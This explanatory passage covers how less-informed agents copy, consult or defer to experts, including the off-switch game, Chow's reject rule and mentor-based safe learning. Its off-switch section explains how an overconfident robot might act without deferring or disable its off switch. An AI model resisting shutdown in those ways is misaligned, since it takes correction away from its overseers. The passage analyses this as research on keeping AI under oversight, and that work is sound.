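The third approach is to choose or train a teacher whose behaviour the student can reproduce. Mammadov and colleagues do this by letting the teacher act only on a summary of what both it and the student can see. In Corners, they checked the summary by training another program to identify the target corner from it. The program was right 25.4 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among four corners, although it could identify the agent's own position perfectly. Students of these restricted teachers succeeded every time in Corners and TunnelVision, and 98 per cent of the time in CollectHealth.

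An earlier method lets the teacher keep all its information but penalises it for acts that the student cannot predict. In the same experiments, this raised success in TunnelVision to 74 per cent, but the teachers did worse in every task. The teachers with restricted information performed almost as well as they had without the restriction, because they could learn good ways to search. But they have to learn these by trial and error, so training the student this way still requires rewards. Such teachers are mainly useful in tasks where the student's own observations, such as camera images, are hard to learn from directly.

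A less drastic change is to make the expert's behaviour less sensitive to details that the student cannot see. Song and colleagues trained some experts with more random noise in their movements than the students would face. These experts learned steadier policies, and their students did better than students of experts trained with the same noise the students faced, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. The benefit disappeared when the students faced no noise.

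*Racing the Clock* (Meher, He and colleagues, 2026) compared two experts. A robot had to find as many objects of a given kind, such as chairs, as it could in an unfamiliar house within a fixed number of steps. One expert knew where every object was and planned the best route between them. The other knew only the rooms it had seen and what such rooms usually contain, so it had to search. The fully informed expert found more objects, but students trained to copy it found fewer than students of the less-informed expert. With 2,000 steps, they found 65.5 per cent of the objects within reach, compared with 72.7 per cent for the other students. The test used only ten houses, but the students of the less-informed expert were ahead at every step limit.

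For the same reason, if Jill can only copy past records, she should copy those of the doctor with the 90 per cent test rather than those of the expert who always knew the cure. The doctor with the test gave every patient drug A, and Jill would score 80 by doing the same.

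## Taking advice, asking and deferring

In the last section, Jill could see only what experts had done. A less-informed agent can often consult an expert instead, or at least imagine what an expert would tell her. Advice can work where copying fails, because an adviser can take into account what the listener does not know.

### What an ideal self would do and what it would advise

Some philosophers hold that a person should do whatever an ideal version of herself would do. In 1995, Michael Smith argued against one reading of this idea with an example from Gary Watson. A squash player has just lost badly and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But if the actual player gets that close, he may lose control and hit the winner, so he should smile and leave the court.

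Smith called the rejected reading the example model because it treats the ideal self as an example to copy. He preferred the advice model, under which a person should do what her ideal self would want her to do, given what she is actually like. Suppose that shaking hands is worth 10, hitting the opponent is worth −100 and leaving is worth 0. By the formula for the action threshold, the player should shake hands only if he is more than 91 per cent sure of keeping his temper. The ideal player is always sure of keeping his, so the actual player can't rely on his example.

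Robert Johnson raised a similar objection to virtue ethics in 2003. Rosalind Hursthouse had proposed that an act is right if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances. Johnson imagines a habitual liar who is trying to reform and writes down each lie he tells to learn when and why he lies. A virtuous person would have no lies to record, but the liar is surely right to keep his list. A defender of virtue ethics could ask instead what a virtuous person would advise the liar to do. The adviser would need to understand bad habits and how people overcome them, and a person may have a good character without knowing these things.

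The advice model does not immediately help Jill, whose problem is ignorance rather than a lack of self-control. If C is the cure, an ideal Jill who knew this would advise her to give C, but Jill cannot learn which drug is the cure from an adviser she has only imagined. She should ask what an expert would recommend to every doctor with her evidence, if the expert had to give them all the same instruction. B would cure the patients of half these doctors, and C would cure the rest. The best instruction for the whole group is to give A.

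### The theorem of the second best

Copying only part of what an expert does can be worse than copying none of it. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general result about this in 1956, called the theory of the second best. They proved that if the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot hold, then in general it is no longer best to meet the others, even if that is still possible.

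For example, suppose buyers value the qth unit of a product at 100 − q. Each unit costs a firm 20 to make and causes pollution that does 40 worth of harm to other people. The best output is 40 units, because buyers value the 40th unit at 60, which is its full cost. A market reaches this output if firms compete and also pay for their pollution. The table shows the total benefit to society, minus all costs, when one or both conditions fail.

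| | Firms pay for pollution | Firms do not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Firms compete | 800 | 0 |
| One firm has a monopoly | 600 | 800 |

A monopoly produces too little when nothing else is wrong, but if the government cannot make firms pay for pollution, the monopoly's low output offsets the tendency to pollute too much. Breaking up the monopoly would then meet one condition of the optimum but eliminate this benefit.

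The expert never gives Jill's patients drug A and always matches the drug to the patient. Jill cannot do this matching, so if she still refuses to give A, her expected utility falls from 80 to −450.

The theorem allows partial copying to succeed in some cases. A less-informed agent can safely adopt one part of an expert's plan if that part's benefit does not depend on the parts she has to leave out. The snowmobiles, for example, were worth sending whichever cave the rescue team searched first.

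### The price of deference

Suppose an agent can defer to a real expert about an act that is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent acts on her own judgement, her expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the expert shares the agent's aims, knows whether the act will succeed and can veto it, the agent gains 10 when it would succeed and loses nothing when it would fail, so deferring has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7.

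If the expert makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the act is good or bad, deferring is worth

$$0.7 \times 10\,(1 - e) - 0.3 \times 20\,e = 7 - 13e$$

Deferring is better than acting alone if e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. An expert only slightly better than a coin toss can be worth deferring to here, because the agent was nearly indifferent about acting.

The required accuracy rises as she becomes surer of what to do. The table keeps the same payoffs and changes the probability of success.

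| Probability of success | Her choice without the expert | Highest error rate at which she should defer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Do nothing | 11% |
| 0.5 | Do nothing | 33% |
| 0.67 | Either | 50% |
| 0.7 | Act | 46% |
| 0.9 | Act | 18% |
| 0.99 | Act | 2% |

The expert may also make the two kinds of error at different rates. If he vetoes good acts at rate f and lets bad ones through at rate g, in the original example she should defer when 7f + 6g is less than 6. She should therefore defer to an expert who catches every bad act, even if he also vetoes 85 per cent of the good ones.

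### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this reasoning to study when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it is unsure how much a proposed act is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the act and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The human is the expert because she knows more than the robot about what she wants.

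Let U be the value of the act to the human and π(U) the probability that she allows it. Switching off is worth 0. Compared with the better of its other two options, the robot gains the following by waiting:

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}$$

A rational human allows the act exactly when U is positive. With such a human, Δ is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In the example above, Δ is 7 − 1 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to Good's theorem, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether the act is good.

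Under a random interruption, such as a lightning strike, the robot would learn nothing about U. Waiting would then never be better than the best alternative. For a human who makes mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that π(U) rises smoothly with U, so that her worst mistakes are also her rarest. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

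$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because these interventions depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if they were unrelated to U. The robot has more reason to wait if it is less certain, or if the human's choices depend more strongly on what the act is worth. If the human is rational and U has a mean of 1, Δ is 0.08 when the standard deviation is 1 and 1.53 when it is 5.

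Deferring is not always right in this model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler would use an off switch badly, so giving the toddler one would be irresponsible.

Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants can make it safer, but it also makes the robot less useful. In one set of simulations, robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made them more willing to wait but reduced the value they produced, and the loss was larger when they had more actions to choose from.

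*The Off-Switch Game* has attracted several criticisms. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) stresses that the robot's incentive to defer is fragile, since a robot that is too certain of what the human wants, and knows her to be irrational, has less reason to let her switch it off. Ryan Carey argued in 2017 that design errors can remove the incentive altogether. Suppose the robot puts the probability of success at 0.99 when the evidence supports only 0.7, and the human errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 8.9, so it acts, although acting is really worth 1 and waiting 5.7. It fails to defer because of the kind of error that the off switch was meant to correct.

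Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a robot has no reason to wait for the human's decision once it has learned everything it can from her. It may still be uncertain, but it no longer expects to learn anything from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide.

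None of these objections refutes the theorem, but they show how much it depends on the agent's own assessment of who knows more. An overconfident doctor who calculates what would be lost by deferring will make the same mistake as Carey's robot.

### When to prefer an expert's judgement

How much must an agent trust an expert before letting him make her decisions? A simple principle is to adopt whatever probability the expert has. This can lead to contradictions when the expert is not certain that his own opinions deserve such trust. In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Kevin Dorst and four co-authors propose a weaker condition. For any quantity X and any number t,

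$$E\big[X \,\big|\, E_{\text{expert}}[X] \ge t\big] \ge t$$

If the agent learns only that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, her own estimate should also be at least t. Dorst and his co-authors prove that an agent meets this condition exactly when she would rather use the expert's opinions than her own in every possible decision. She also meets it exactly when she always expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own.

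Suppose a colleague tells Jill that he is 99 per cent sure which drug is the cure, but she knows that he is right only 95 per cent of the time when he says this. He does not meet the condition, because learning that he is at least 99 per cent sure of B makes her only 95 per cent sure of it. If Jill let him decide, she would do as badly as when she overrated a test of the same accuracy. She does better by treating his opinion as evidence and giving A. A colleague who claimed 99 per cent but was right 99.9 per cent of the time would meet the condition. He might miss some good risks, but Jill could not do better by ignoring him.

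### Abstaining and passing cases on

In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that identifies patterns, such as printed characters, should refuse to give an answer. Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, a mistake costs 1 and a refusal costs d. If the machine's most probable answer has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. It should therefore refuse when

$$1 - p > d$$

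Jill's drug A works as a refusal of this kind. It is worth 20 less than giving the cure, and a mistake is worth 1100 less, so d is 20/1100 and Chow's rule gives the same 98.2 per cent threshold as before.

Chow also showed how mistakes and refusals trade off. In the last cases the machine refuses, its chance of a mistake is almost exactly d. If d is 0.1, refusing another 100 such cases prevents about ten mistakes. At first a few refusals prevent many mistakes, but further refusals prevent fewer.

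If the machine passes refused cases to a person, d becomes the person's error rate plus the cost of her time. That error rate should be measured on the cases she receives, which are probably harder than average. Suppose a clerk misreads 2 per cent of all characters but 15 per cent of smudged ones. A machine with a 12 per cent chance of misreading a smudged character should keep it, even though the clerk is better overall.

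Chow's rule assumes that the machine's probabilities are right, but in an unfamiliar situation the machine may be very confident and wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that make an agent ask for help when its experience does not cover the current case.

### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns a probability to each of many models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β, then follows maxmin expected utility over that set. Suppose one model has probability 0.9 and predicts that a new act is worth 0.9, while another has probability 0.08 and predicts that it is worth 0. If β is 0.95, the agent includes both models, values the new act at 0, and prefers a familiar act worth 0.5 under both. If β is 0.85, it includes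 only the first model and tries the new act.

An agent this cautious would never learn whether the actions it avoids are actually bad, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor who can act in its place. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It works out how well that mentor would do in that world, and defers if the result beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers if all its own options have a worst-case value of zero.

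Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while its probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove a safety result for events that have never happened before. Let w be the prior probability of the true model. For an event E, imagine a second model that is identical to the true one except that all rewards stop if E happens, and let its prior probability be c times w. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the act, is at most

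$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

The proof relies on no evidence being able to distinguish the two models until E happens, so the second model keeps its probability relative to the true one however much the agent learns. If β is high enough, the second model stays in the agent's set, so the agent assigns zero value to causing E. The designers do not need to know in advance what E is.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, β = 0.95 gives no guarantee, and limiting the risk to 1 per cent requires β = 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first acts, which would raise the probability of the true model before the agent took over. The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave a promising but unprecedented cure to the mentor.

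The guarantee also requires the true model to be among those the agent considers. The results do not establish how long learning takes, and the calculations are impractical unless the set of models is very simple. The guarantee does not protect against a disaster that the mentor would cause.

### Asking where errors cannot be undone

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) takes a different approach, which requires no probabilities for models of the world. In each of T rounds, an agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each act has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreversible harm, but the agent never observes these chances. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds minus the agent's.

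To learn anything about situations it has not asked about, the agent needs to generalise from similar ones. Let μ(x, a) be the chance that act a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and let π be the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues assume that, for any two situations x and x′,

$$|\mu(x, \pi(x)) - \mu(x, \pi(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

So in a situation x near x′, the mentor's act for x′ is almost as safe as the mentor's act for x.

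This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe act, and learning the safe act in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. The agent has to guess in the 9,000 or more sections it hasn't asked about, and makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake carries only about a 0.0025 per cent chance of catastrophe, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is about 1 in 77,000.

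The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of answers. Policies of the form "treat if the reading is above some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy treats a low reading and leaves a higher one untreated. Plaut and colleagues require a finite VC dimension and situations that are not too concentrated in a few places. They need a stricter condition if an adversary can choose each situation exactly.

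Their agent runs a standard learning method that predicts what the mentor would do. Before following a prediction, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor recommended the same act, and asks for help if it finds none close enough. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps each one small. Both the agent's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks fall to zero as T grows.

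This result concerns only safety, and a safe agent could still be useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that also need to earn rewards, in a world where one action can permanently change which situations are reachable. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that ruins its prospects in the first round falls further behind the mentor in every later round.

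They prove that an agent with a sufficiently strong safety guarantee will also earn nearly as much as the mentor. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and the guarantee limits the agent's total safety shortfall to R, the agent loses at most (T + 1)R in reward over T rounds. With 1,000 rounds and R equal to 0.02, it loses at most about 20.

Learning can be very slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the bounds on both the average loss and the share of rounds spent asking shrink roughly in proportion to

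$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 3 per cent after a million rounds if n is 1, 53 per cent if n is 10 and 93 per cent if n is 100. With n = 10, reaching 1 per cent would take about 10⁴⁴ rounds. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of past examples could improve the bounds considerably, because the agent would not have to ask about every kind of situation.

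The agent must also see everything that matters to the mentor's choice. Suppose Jill's mentor knows each patient's blood type but Jill does not. Two patients may look identical to her, but the mentor may prescribe B for one and C for the other. The assumption about similar situations then fails, because the distance between the two cases is zero but giving one patient the other's drug would be fatal.

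### When experts are scarce or costly

Asking takes an expert's time and may delay the decision. In the example where the probability of success is 0.7, deferring to an expert who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth 5.7. That is 4.7 more than acting alone, so the agent should ask only if the total loss from the expert's time and any delay is below 4.7.

If an expert can answer only one of several questions, the agent should ask the one whose answer would raise her expected payoff most, which may not be the one she is least sure about. With payoffs of +10 for success and −20 for failure, a perfect expert adds 6 to the expected payoff of a decision with a 0.7 chance of success, but only 1 to one with a 0.95 chance. If the stakes in the second decision are ten times as high, his help there adds 10, so she should ask about that one.

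### When experts have their own interests

An expert who wants a different outcome from the decision maker may not tell the truth. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this problem in 1982. In their main example, the state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and only the expert sees it. The decision maker wants to choose a number as close to the state as possible, while the expert wants her to choose the state plus b. He can say anything, and she cannot check it.

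If she believed everything he said, he would add b to the true number. If she expected this and subtracted b, he would add more. She therefore can't trust a precise report, but she can trust a vague one in some cases. With b = 0.1, the expert can credibly say whether the state is above or below 0.3. She chooses 0.65 if he says it is above and 0.15 if he says it is below. When the state is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. He therefore prefers 0.15 when the state is lower than 0.3 and 0.65 when it is higher, so he has no reason to lie.

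Valsecchi (2018) explains in *Learning from Experts* that when the expert's and the decision maker's aims differ in every state of the world, the expert can reveal only which of a limited number of ranges contains the state. Closer aims allow more precise communication. There is also always an equilibrium in which the decision maker ignores the expert and the expert has no reason to say anything informative.

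The decision maker can instead let the expert choose for her. The table gives her average squared error in Crawford and Sobel's example, assuming advice is as informative as possible.

| Expert's bias b | Takes his advice | Lets him choose | Ignores him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

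If the expert's bias, b, is below about 0.29, she does best by letting him decide. He then uses all his information, and she loses only b² on average. If the bias is larger, she should decide alone.

Consulting a second expert can also help. Valsecchi describes a 2001 model by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan in which two experts know the state and speak in turn. The decision maker never learns everything, but she always benefits from hearing both experts if they are biased in opposite directions. In other models, she can ask many experts, or consult the same expert repeatedly, which gives him a reputation to protect.

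A concern for reputation can also make advice worse. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) considers an expert who wants the listener to make the right choice but also wants to seem competent. He can say "take the action", which is right half the time, or he can add a condition, such as "take the action only if you have this symptom". The condition is useful only if he is competent, and neither he nor the listener is sure of that. If she follows a conditional rule and it fails, she will think less of him.

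In one of Davies's examples, the expert has a 25 per cent chance of being competent, and adding the condition to his advice raises the chance of a correct choice from 50 to 60 per cent. The listener's probability that the expert is competent rises to 37.5 per cent if the advice with the condition works and falls to about 6 per cent if it fails. The expert values his reputation at w times the square root of that probability, so a loss of reputation matters more to him than an equal gain. If a correct choice is worth 1 to him, he leaves out the condition when w is more than about 3.07. Davies shows that the listener can get the advice with the condition by making the expert's future pay independent of how this advice turns out.

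### Not knowing what to ask

The listener in Davies's model does not know which conditions might matter, so she can neither ask for the missing one nor blame the expert afterwards for leaving it out. A less-informed agent often has this problem even when the expert is honest and has no reputation to protect. If Jill asks a pharmacologist whether B or C is more often the cure, he may truthfully answer that each is the cure equally often, without mentioning that blood type determines which one is.

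She will usually learn more by describing the patient and her aims, and asking what the pharmacologist would want to know before prescribing. He can then raise questions she hadn't thought to ask, as well as answer them, and notice if she is missing a fact he had taken for granted.

An agent has to notice that it needs help before it can ask for it. Plaut and colleagues assume that their agent can measure perfectly how far a new situation is from earlier ones, and they call detecting unfamiliar cases a major open problem. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 unfamiliar situations, and acting alone in any of them carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. If it fails to recognise 5 per cent of them as unfamiliar, it acts alone 50 times, and its chance of causing at least one catastrophe is about 39 per cent, however good its mentor is.
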